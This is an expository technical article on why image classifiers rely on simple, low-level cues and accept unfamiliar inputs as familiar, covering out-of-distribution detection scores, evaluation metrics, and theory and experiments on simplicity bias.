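# Why deep networks rely on low-level features and label out-of-distribution inputs as in-distribution

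## How a classifier is used to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Inputs from the training source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The task matters particularly for image classifiers, because an ordinary classifier assigns every input one of the labels it was trained on. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has no label for apples. It will label a picture of an apple as one of its ten classes, such as airplane, bird or truck, sometimes with a very high probability. Most OOD research uses the term to mean an image of a class that was absent from training.

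The easiest safeguard is to use the same network to compute a score for how familiar the input looks, and to distrust the label when the score is low. This is called a supervised detector because the network was trained on labelled in-distribution images. Supervised detectors work well on some unfamiliar images and badly on others. One explanation for the bad cases is that the network learns to rely on simple, low-level properties such as colour or texture, because these are enough to tell the known classes apart. An unknown object with the right colour or texture would then look like a member of a known class.

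### From pixels to probabilities

A deep network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide the stack into two parts. The first and much larger part turns the image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, typically some hundreds or thousands of numbers. These are the penultimate features, so called because they come out of the last layer but one. The second part is a single linear layer. For every known class $c$ it has a vector of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, which give a class score, or logit:

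$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training adjusts the weights in both parts so that the correct label gets a high probability on the labelled images. The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The logits depend on the image only through $h(x)$, so two images with identical features have identical logits and probabilities, and any score computed from these numbers is the same for both. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if it has whatever features separate the two.

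### Three familiarity scores

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ and accepts the input as ID if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Choosing $\tau$ requires no OOD images. For example, in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) set it so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID images.

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed:

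$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that the top probability is a poor measure of confidence. Their classifier, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But detection depends only on how inputs rank, and a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

Liu and colleagues stay with the logits and skip the conversion to probabilities. Their energy is $E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$ (leaving out a scaling constant, the temperature, which is 1 here). Low energy means familiar, so the familiarity score is its negative:

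$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

The two scores satisfy $\log s_{\text{MSP}} = z_{\max} - s_{\text{energy}}$, so the MSP depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 10 and 6 give an MSP of 0.98, and so do logits of 4 and 0, but the negative energies are 10.02 and 4.02. Liu and colleagues show the same effect with a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from the SVHN dataset. The MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, and the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

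The third score goes back a step, to the penultimate features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class over the training images, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features scatter around their class means. The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance to the nearest mean, scaled by that scatter:

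$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The scaling gives a deviation less weight in directions where ID features vary a lot and more weight in directions where they vary little. Lee and colleagues turned to features because the softmax returns a high probability for an input far from the boundary between classes, even if the input is also far from all the training data. Their full method also uses scores from earlier layers and a small, calculated perturbation of the image.

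### What FPR95 and AUROC count

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. For example, if a threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 ID images and 600 of 1,000 OOD images, the FPR95 is 60%. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines the measure this way. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about forty methods, treats OOD as the positive class. Its similarly named figure is not interchangeable with this one, because it measures the share of ID images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images.

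AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores as more familiar than a random OOD image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that it stays the same whichever group one calls positive. The invented test contains a million such pairs. The threshold shows that 380,000 of them are ranked correctly (950 accepted ID images times 400 rejected OOD images) and 30,000 incorrectly. In the other 590,000 pairs, both images fall on the same side of the threshold and either could have the higher score, so an FPR95 of 60% is compatible with any AUROC from 0.38 to 0.97.

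Changing the score can improve one measure and worsen the other. When Liu and colleagues used photographs of textures as OOD images for a CIFAR-10 network, switching from MSP to energy improved the FPR95 from 59% to 53% but worsened the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.852.

### New classes and changed appearances

An input can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class (semantic shift) or because a known class looks different (covariate shift), as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes covariate shift as a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of images, that leaves $P(y|x)$, the distribution of labels given an image, unchanged. It describes semantic shift as the appearance of labels that do not overlap with the training labels. Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as in-distribution (ID), so they treat rejecting it as an error.

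It is not always clear whether an input belongs to a new class or to a known class with an unusual appearance. Yang and colleagues describe a classifier for dogs and vehicles that receives a cat. The cat's label is new, but the classifier may in effect separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat belongs to a known class and only looks unusual. Yang and colleagues excluded such cases from their dataset.

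Researchers also divide OOD data into near-OOD, which is hard to tell from ID data, and far-OOD, which is plainly different, but their criteria vary. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD data as having only semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having obvious covariate shift. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses the degree of covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues group data by image content for CIFAR-10 and by measured difficulty for ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When data are grouped by measured difficulty, near-OOD data are harder by definition.

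Their AUROC results for the three scores, each an average over several OOD datasets, look like this:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.74 |

On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, MSP and energy detect "far" inputs, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, slightly less well than "near" ones. Both methods can therefore score an input as familiar even when a person would easily see that it is different.

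The Mahalanobis score's poor performance is surprising given Lee and colleagues' results. Using a CIFAR-10 network and images of house numbers as OOD inputs, they found an FPR95 of about 68% for MSP, 45% for the plain Mahalanobis score and under 4% for their full method. Zhang and colleagues criticize several earlier papers, including Lee and colleagues', for tuning their settings on test samples, which may explain some of the difference in results.

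### Low-level, simple and spurious cues

A cue is a property of the input that one could use to predict the label, such as colour, texture, background or shape. A feature is a number the network computes, which may or may not track a cue. Many papers use "feature" for both. The explanation for detector failures uses three adjectives for cues, with different meanings.

- A low-level cue is a local or statistical property of the image, such as colour or texture. Its opposite is a semantic cue, which depends on what the object is.
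- A simple cue predicts the label through a simple function, for instance a single linear boundary.
- A spurious cue goes with the label in the training data without defining the class, like the water behind a waterbird.

For a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, redness is a low-level and simple feature, but it is hardly spurious, since it is a large part of what ripeness looks like. If the label instead depends on whether two corner pixels have the same brightness, the cue is very low-level but not simple, because no single linear boundary on the two brightness values can separate "same" from "different". A photographer's name printed under every picture of a horse would be a spurious cue but not a low-level one, because the network would have to recognize the text to use it.

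Simple cues need not be low-level. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that, in photographs of faces, ethnicity was an easier cue for networks than age when both predicted the label equally well. Neither is a plain pixel statistic, though skin tone may be part of what makes ethnicity easy. That paper uses "simple" to mean low Kolmogorov complexity, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Definitions vary, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists several, including one based on a cue's position and size in the image.

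Much of the literature does not clearly separate shortcut bias, simplicity bias and spurious cues. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a single definition for "Shortcut Bias/Simplicity Bias". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) says that "spurious" and "shortcut" are largely synonyms in practice, but it distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label from how available the cue is to the network. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. So a theorem about linearly separable cues can't be applied to texture in photographs without first showing that texture is the simple cue there.

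### The explanation as four links

Spelled out, the explanation makes four claims:

1. The training data offer several cues that predict the label.
2. Training favours the simple ones.
3. The network does not learn the other cues, or learns them and does not use them.
4. The detector accepts an outside input that carries the favoured cues.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a later one can fail while the earlier ones hold.

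Suppose a classifier learns to tell strawberries from limes by colour alone, although shape or seeds would also suffice. The network has one feature, $r$, which measures how far red outweighs green. Strawberries average $r = 1$ and limes $r = -1$, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class, and the logits are $2r$ for strawberry and $-2r$ for lime. A photograph of a fire engine, a class the network has never seen, has $r = 1$. Its logits are 2 and −2, so the network labels it "strawberry" with a probability of 0.98. A pale strawberry at $r = 0.8$ gets only 0.96. The fire engine also has a higher negative energy (2.02 against 1.64) and a higher Mahalanobis score (0, the best possible, against −1). No threshold on any of these three scores can accept the pale strawberry and reject the fire engine, even though redness is a real property of strawberries and not a spurious feature.

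Small changes to the training data or the activation function can change which features a network relies on. If the training set had contained many green, unripe strawberries, colour would have predicted the label poorly and the network would have needed other features. Even when simple cues are available, a network does not necessarily prefer them. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), networks trained on collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs relied mostly on the simpler digits when they used ReLU, the common activation function that sets negative values to zero. Other activation functions, learned for the purpose, shifted the preference towards either the digits or the photographs.

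Suppose the fruit classifier also computes a feature for seeds, but the final layer gives it a weight of zero. The fire engine's MSP is still 0.98, but the Mahalanobis score now reflects the missing seeds and may reject it. Whether a feature was never learned or was learned but not used therefore matters for detection. There is some reason to think that networks learn features they don't use. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work in which researchers recovered the defining cues of a class by retraining only the last layer. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small learned weights weaken information that would separate known classes from unknown ones.

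Whether a detector accepts an OOD input also depends on the input itself. A grey pigeon at $r = 0$ gets a probability of 0.5, which any sensible threshold rejects, even though the classifier depends on colour as much as before. A brake light at $r = 2$ gets an MSP above 0.999 and a Mahalanobis score of −25, so the logit-based detector accepts it and the feature-based one rejects it. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) separates OOD images that carry the training set's spurious background from those that carry neither that background nor the class cue. Feature-based detectors had an advantage on the images with neither, but the images with the background remained hard to detect. Zhang and Ranganath, in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also say that detectors perform poorly on OOD images that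 share a background with ID images.

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) give a reason to expect this. They propose that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features but not to the presence of new ones. If so, the fire engine's ladder and wheels do not affect the detector's output as long as the red is present.

An accepted OOD image is weak evidence on its own that a network relies on low-level features, because high scores can have other causes. Hendrycks and Gimpel point to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability, regardless of which cue produced the logit. To show that the fire engine was accepted because it is red, one would have to change its color and score the image again.

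## Theory of why training favours simple cues

Researchers have proved several versions of the idea that training favours simple cues and neglects the others, all for networks much simpler than those used on photographs. The easiest introduction to these results is a calculation for a linear classifier, which takes only a few lines.

### A strong cue and a weak cue

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each input consist of two numbers, $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0.1y$. Either number alone gives away the label, but the first cue has a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 0.1. A linear classifier computes the logit $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts its sign. The margin measures how far the logit lies on the correct side of zero:

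$$m = y\,f(x) = w_1 + 0.1\,w_2$$

Training lowers the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is the two-class form of the usual cross-entropy loss. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{0.1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The two weights always grow at rates in the ratio 1 to 0.1, so if both start at zero, $w_1 = c$ and $w_2 = 0.1c$ for some scale $c$ that grows during training. The strong cue contributes $c$ to the margin, while the weak cue contributes only $0.1 \times 0.1c = 0.01c$, because a small weight multiplies a small number. The strong cue therefore supplies about 99% of the total margin of $1.01c$.

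Reversing the weak cue moves the logit from $1.01c$ to $0.99c$, so the classifier gives the same label with almost the same confidence. Reversing the strong cue instead moves the logit to $-0.99c$ and flips the label. Longer training increases $c$ but doesn't change the ratio between the two cues' contributions to the logit.

This shows a preference for strong cues, but not for simple ones. Both cues here are equally simple, since a single threshold on either number predicts the label. Measuring the second cue in units ten times smaller would make the preference disappear. A linear classifier also can't use a complex cue, so it can't show a preference between simple and complex ones. Testing for that preference requires a network that could learn either kind of cue. The evidence would be that the network learns the simple cue when both are equally strong, or that something about the network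 makes simple cues effectively stronger.

### How one cue stops the network from learning another

Both rates above contain the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. The strong cue makes the margin grow fast, which slows the growth of the weak cue's weight too. At time $t = 100$, the weak cue's weight is about 0.45, compared with about 4.4 if the strong cue were absent.

This effect has the name gradient starvation, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced. In that paper the cues differed in frequency: a cue present in every example of a class slowed the learning of a cue present in only some of them. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, looked at differences in strength and gave a formal definition. They study a network so wide that its weights hardly move during training, which theorists call the lazy or neural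 tangent kernel regime. The outputs are then a linear function of the weights $\theta$:

$$\hat{y} = \Phi_0\,\theta$$

Here $\Phi_0$ holds the slope of each output with respect to each weight at the start of training. Pezeshki and colleagues multiply each row by its label and split the resulting matrix into orthogonal directions by singular value decomposition. Each direction $j$ is a "feature", its singular value $s_j$ is the feature's strength, and $z_j^*$ is the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the response to $j$:

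$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

The gradient starvation theorem applies to two-class classification with cross-entropy loss, weight decay and two features of unequal strength. If the features are slightly coupled, meaning the same training examples carry some of both, the stronger feature reduces how much the network learns of the weaker one. This starvation does not occur when each feature appears in its own example.

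These features are mathematical directions and need not correspond to anything like colour or shape. The two-cue example illustrates the mechanism but not the formal definition, because every input in it carries both cues in the same proportion and the decomposition would merge them into a single feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a non-linear network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a margin of 0.1, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. This result comes closer to showing a preference for simplicity, because a curved boundary would have had a much wider margin.

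### Why simple functions can act as strong cues

The theory of gradient starvation takes the strengths of cues as given, so it explains a preference for simple cues only if simple cues are stronger. Research on spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones, gives a reason why they might be.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove that training splits into separate directions, which are functions of the input, each learned at its own rate. The neural tangent kernel determines both the functions and their rates. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, networks learn smoother functions more easily. A smooth function thus has the same advantage as the strong cue in the linear example, even without being scaled up. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022)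 extends such results to deep networks with convolutional and residual layers, still in the lazy regime.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) separate simplicity from strength more directly in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the simpler, low-frequency waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest.

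Rahaman and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a theorem about ReLU networks with $d$-dimensional inputs. In almost all directions, the component of the network's function at frequency $k$ shrinks like $k^{-(d+1)}$. The size of the weights also limits these components, and weights grow only gradually during training. A network early in training may therefore be unable to produce large, rapid oscillations. This is a plausible account of the order in which networks learn, but the theorem only describes a network's function at a single moment.

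In this research, "frequency" means how quickly the network's output changes as the input moves through the space of possible images, not how fine the detail in an image is. Fine stripes are a high-frequency pattern in an image, but an output that rises steadily with the contrast of a fixed stripe pattern is a low-frequency function. So spectral bias doesn't imply that networks prefer coarse, blurry cues to fine texture. It also doesn't imply that they prefer low-level cues. For example, whether two corner pixels match is a low-level cue, but it flips whenever either pixel switches between dark and bright.

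Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also found that this bias is sensitive to the low frequencies common in natural images, so the two kinds of frequency are connected. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

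Spectral bias mainly affects the order in which a network learns. A network will eventually learn the complex parts of a function if the training data require them. Rahaman and colleagues showed this by adding waves to the target values for MNIST digits. The network fitted low-frequency waves right away, which hurt its performance on held-out digits. It fitted high-frequency waves only later, after a period in which it had learned the true labels but not the waves.

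The two ideas could plausibly combine, though none of these papers proves that they do. The network would learn the smooth cue first, the loss would fall close to zero, and no gradient would remain for the complex cue. However, Rahaman and colleagues trained their networks to match numerical targets and used squared error for the digits, whereas gradient starvation depends on cross-entropy. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the learning dynamics are much more complicated under cross-entropy. What counts as simple also depends on the data. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a surface with a complicated shape.

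### Networks that depend on one direction

A network in the lazy regime doesn't learn new features, so this regime is a poor model of practical deep learning. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove a result for the rich regime, in which the network does learn features from the data. They first define a form of simplicity bias without listing the cues in advance.

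Let $P$ be a projection that keeps the part of the input in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and let $P_\perp$ keep the rest. A classifier $f$ with $d$-dimensional inputs has low-dimensional input dependence if some $P$ meets these conditions:

- $k$ is much smaller than $d$.
- For two random inputs $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$, the mixture $Px^{(1)} + P_\perp x^{(2)}$ gets the same label as $x^{(1)}$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon_1$.
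- A separate model trained only on $P_\perp x$ reaches an accuracy within $\epsilon_2$ of that of $f$.

Both $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ must be small, meaning that the classifier ignores almost everything outside a small subspace, even though what it ignores could predict the label about as well.

The definition requires the classifier to neglect part of the input, but that part need not be more complex than the part it uses. If a hundred coordinates that are always zero are added to the two-cue example, the linear classifier meets all the conditions with $k = 1$, $d = 102$ and both error terms equal to zero, even though the two cues are equally simple.

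The theorem assumes data in which one coordinate is simpler than the rest. This coordinate, $x_1$, is at least $\gamma$ for the positive class and at most $-\gamma$ for the negative class, so a single threshold separates them. In every other coordinate, the positive class includes the values $-1$ and $+1$ and the negative class includes 0, so no single threshold works. At least one of these coordinates still separates the classes perfectly, for example if its value is always near 0 for the negative class and near $-1$ or $+1$ for the positive class. The coordinates are independent given the label.

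Morwani and colleagues prove that, if $\gamma \geq 1$ and the single hidden layer is infinitely wide, the classifier with the largest possible margin depends on $x_1$ alone. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(1+\gamma x_1) - \text{ReLU}(1-\gamma x_1)$$

An earlier theorem connects this to training. If gradient flow converges, it converges to the classifier with the largest margin. The result holds for any number of complex coordinates. According to Morwani and colleagues, previous theorems, such as Shah and colleagues' (2020), covered only very specialised datasets of this type.

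When $\gamma \geq 1$, the classes are at least 2 apart along $x_1$ and at most 1 apart along any single complex coordinate, so the simple cue is stronger than any one complex cue. But a hundred complex coordinates that each separate the classes by 1 would together put them 10 apart, and the network would still ignore them if $\gamma$ were 1. Strength alone can't explain that, so the theorem does show that training favours the simpler cue. A companion theorem for the lazy regime requires $\gamma \geq 7$ and covers a much narrower dataset.

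Morwani and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real data. They froze a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been trained on ImageNet, and trained a new one-hidden-layer network on its 2,048 features. For ImageNet, a 150-dimensional subspace of these features largely determined the predicted class. Replacing the part of an image's features outside the subspace with values from another image changed 13% of the predictions, whereas replacing the part inside it changed 99.8%. A second network trained only on the outside part reached an accuracy of 69.6%, compared with 72.0% for the first.

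The new network had therefore failed to use a lot of useful information. But its inputs were the features of a deep network, not pixels, so the 150 dimensions could easily represent semantic cues. The experiment supports the claim that networks use few of the available dimensions, but doesn't show that those dimensions are low-level.

### How a few directions win early in training

Morwani and colleagues describe the solution that training reaches. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) analyses training from the start, without assuming that a cue separates the classes linearly. It studies a network with one hidden layer and initial weights very close to zero.

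Each hidden neuron has a weight vector $v$, which determines what it responds to. While all weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero for every input, so the neurons barely affect one another. How fast a neuron grows then depends on the size of a single function of its direction. Leaving out a slight smoothing of the ReLU, the function for $n$ training examples is

$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\text{ReLU}(v\cdot x_i)$$

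A neuron grows fastest in the directions where $G$ is largest or most negative. The growth is exponential, so a small advantage in rate soon becomes a large difference in size. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the large neurons cluster around these few directions and that all other neurons stay negligible. The number of directions depends on the data, not on the number of neurons. The clustering persists until the weights reach an ordinary size.

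The XOR pattern illustrates this. It has two positive examples at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and two negative ones at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so no straight line separates the classes. A neuron pointing at $(1,0)$ has $G = 1/8$, and one pointing at $(0,1)$ has $G = -1/8$. For a neuron halfway between them, the contributions of the positive and negative examples cancel and $G = 0$. Neurons therefore turn towards the four examples and grow in those directions.

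For data clustered around these four points, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the bias gets stronger later in training. As the loss approaches zero, the share of the weights outside the four directions also shrinks toward zero. This result depends on an assumption about a network with four neurons. They support this assumption with simulations and partial proofs. When they trained a network with 4,096 neurons on such data, almost all the neurons ended up aligned with the four directions.

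The XOR theorem shows that training concentrates the network on a few directions. It doesn't show whether training favours simple cues over complex ones, because the data don't contain two alternative predictive cues. The data may have more than two coordinates, but the symmetry assumptions make the additional ones look the same in both classes, so they can't help to predict the label.

Tsoy and Konstantinov did run such a contest with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Each training image showed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the digit always matched the photograph's class. At various points in training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's last-layer features to recognise the photographs in images whose digits and photographs were mismatched. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

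Accuracy then fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Removing the penalty on large weights in the linear classifier eliminated the fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times larger. So the features still contained the information about the photographs, but it had become very weak compared with the information about the digits. A detector that uses features might still pick up the weaker signal.

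### How the amount of data changes the preferred cue

In the results so far, the simple cue predicts the label perfectly or almost perfectly, but in practice a simple cue is often less reliable than a complex one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for which cue a network will prefer in that case. The rule comes from minimum description length, the principle that the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest description of it.

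Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ images that they already have. One can first send a predictive model $p$ and then only the corrections that its predictions need. The expected cost in bits is

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y|x)\right]$$

The first term is the length of the model's description, which is counted once. The second is the length of the corrections, which are counted for every image. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves like the model with the smallest total length.

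For example, suppose a model based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, and a model based on shape takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. If each model's confidence matches its accuracy, the corrections take 0.469 bits per image for the colour model and 0.081 for the shape model. Sending the labels of two equally common classes without a model takes 1 bit per image.

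| Number of images | No model | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 147 | 1,008 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 569 | 1,081 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,790 | 1,808 |

Colour becomes worth using at about 190 images, and shape overtakes it at about 2,300. If colour were also right 99% of the time, its total would be 900 bits lower than shape's at every dataset size, and more data would never make shape the better choice. The concern in OOD detection is with cues that do separate the known classes, so collecting more images of the same kind wouldn't help.

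More data can also make a network less robust. Marty and colleagues tested their rule on networks trained to tell small MNIST digits from large ones. The images also had colours that partly predicted the label, and some had watermarks that predicted it very well but came in many patterns that the network had to memorise. With more data, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on digit shape in one set of experiments, and from digit shape to the watermarks in another. In the second set, the preference for simplicity protected the networks from a spurious cue while data were limited.

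Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the rule predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues also note that their candidate models use completely separate cues, which is rarely possible with real images.

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a neural network, so Marty and colleagues estimate its length from how many examples a network needs to learn each cue alone. This makes a cue simple by definition if a network can learn it from few examples. The theory is still predictive, because they use networks trained on single cues to predict what happens when the cues compete. But it doesn't explain why colour is easier for a network to learn than shape.

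### Learning cues that don't predict the label

A network can also pick up irrelevant low-level properties without any preference for simplicity. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, study data in which core features determine the label and background features have nothing to do with it. An input is a sum of both:

$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\,z_j\,m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j\,m_j$$

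The $m_j$ are orthogonal directions, and the $z_j$ are random amounts between 0 and 1. The core features are enough to predict $y$, and the background carries no information about it, but a two-layer ReLU network still learns the background.

ReLU networks learn background features because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for some inputs, and those inputs don't change its weights. Early in training, many neurons each come to respond almost exclusively to one class. For a neuron that prefers the positive class, positive examples push its weight on a background feature up and negative examples push it down. In a linear network, every neuron is always active, so if the background amount averages 0.5 and the classes are equally common, each push has an average size of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and the two cancel. In the ReLU network, the negative examples rarely activate the neuron, so their push nearly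 disappears and the weight grows.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that such a network reaches a very low loss on inputs like the training data but still has a substantial loss when the background amounts turn negative. They also prove that a linear network in the same setting doesn't accumulate the background features. Their evidence for deep networks is weaker. They put a border of red pixels, unrelated to the class, around CIFAR-10 images, and pictures of what a ResNet had learned showed clear differences in colour. This is a visual impression and doesn't measure how much the network relied on red.

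Feature contamination probably explains errors on known objects in new surroundings better than confident errors on unknown objects. Neurons for both classes pick up the background in the same way, so by symmetry an input with only background should excite both groups about equally, and their effects on the logit should roughly cancel. The network would then give the two classes similar probabilities, and a detector based on the maximum softmax probability could reject the input.

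### From labels to familiarity scores

The proofs about feature learning don't go beyond networks with one hidden layer. Morwani and colleagues explain in a preprint of their paper that theorists don't understand the training of deeper networks well enough to extend the result. The theorems also apply to cues already defined as coordinates, directions or frequencies, so only experiments can show which cues in photographs are simple.

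These theorems also cover only labels and losses, not familiarity scores. A neglected cue can still affect a feature-based score, like the unused seed feature in the fruit classifier, and in the linear classifier the effect can be large. Suppose each cue's standard deviation within a class is a tenth of its strength, and an unfamiliar input has the usual strong cue but a reversed weak cue. Its logit is $0.99c$ instead of $1.01c$, so a detector using any score based on the logit will almost certainly accept it. But the weak cue is 0.2 away from its class mean, or 20 standard deviations. A Mahalanobis score computed from the two cues would be −400, compared with about −2 for a typical familiar input, so a detector using that score would easily reject the input.

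## Experiments on data built with simple and complex cues

Nobody knows exactly which cues in a collection of photographs predict the label, or how reliably, so researchers build datasets and put the cues in themselves. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built several datasets that test one simple cue against many complex ones. They define a cue's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. This definition doesn't depend on which cues networks learn easily, so it doesn't by itself imply that networks prefer simple ones.

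### Slabs and stacked images

In the artificial datasets, each cue is a number between −1 and 1. For a linear cue, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. A k-slab cue has k separate regions that alternate between the classes. With three slabs, the negative examples are in the middle and the positive ones are on both sides, so separating them takes two thresholds. Five slabs take four thresholds, and seven slabs take six.

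Every cue predicts the label perfectly and has a gap of 0.2 between neighbouring regions. The simple cue therefore has no advantage from a wider gap, which matters because even a linear classifier relies more on cues with wider gaps. A typical dataset has one linear cue and 49 five-slab cues. Shah and colleagues also rotate the data at random, so the network's 50 inputs are mixtures of the cues, and it has to learn to extract the linear one.

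Shah and colleagues' image dataset also pairs a simple cue with a complex one. Each image of one class shows an MNIST zero above a CIFAR-10 automobile, and each image of the other shows the digit one above a truck. The digits are the simple cue, and the vehicles are harder to tell apart, but GoogLeNet, a standard image network, classified them with 95.4% accuracy when they trained it on the vehicle photographs alone.

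### Why the slab cue doesn't get started

Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for a smaller dataset. The linear cue is $x_1 = y$. The three-slab cue $x_2$ is 0 for negative examples and randomly $+1$ or $-1$ for positive ones, and the other $d-2$ inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer of $K$ ReLU neurons, and training changes only the weights into that layer. The loss is the hinge loss, which falls to zero once an example's margin reaches 1. After a fixed number of training steps, the test error is very small and, with high probability, every neuron $j$ has weights of about this size:

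$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{K}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dK}\,\log d}\right)$$

The weight on the linear cue is at least about $\sqrt{d}$ times the weight on the slab cue, which has hardly moved from its random starting value.

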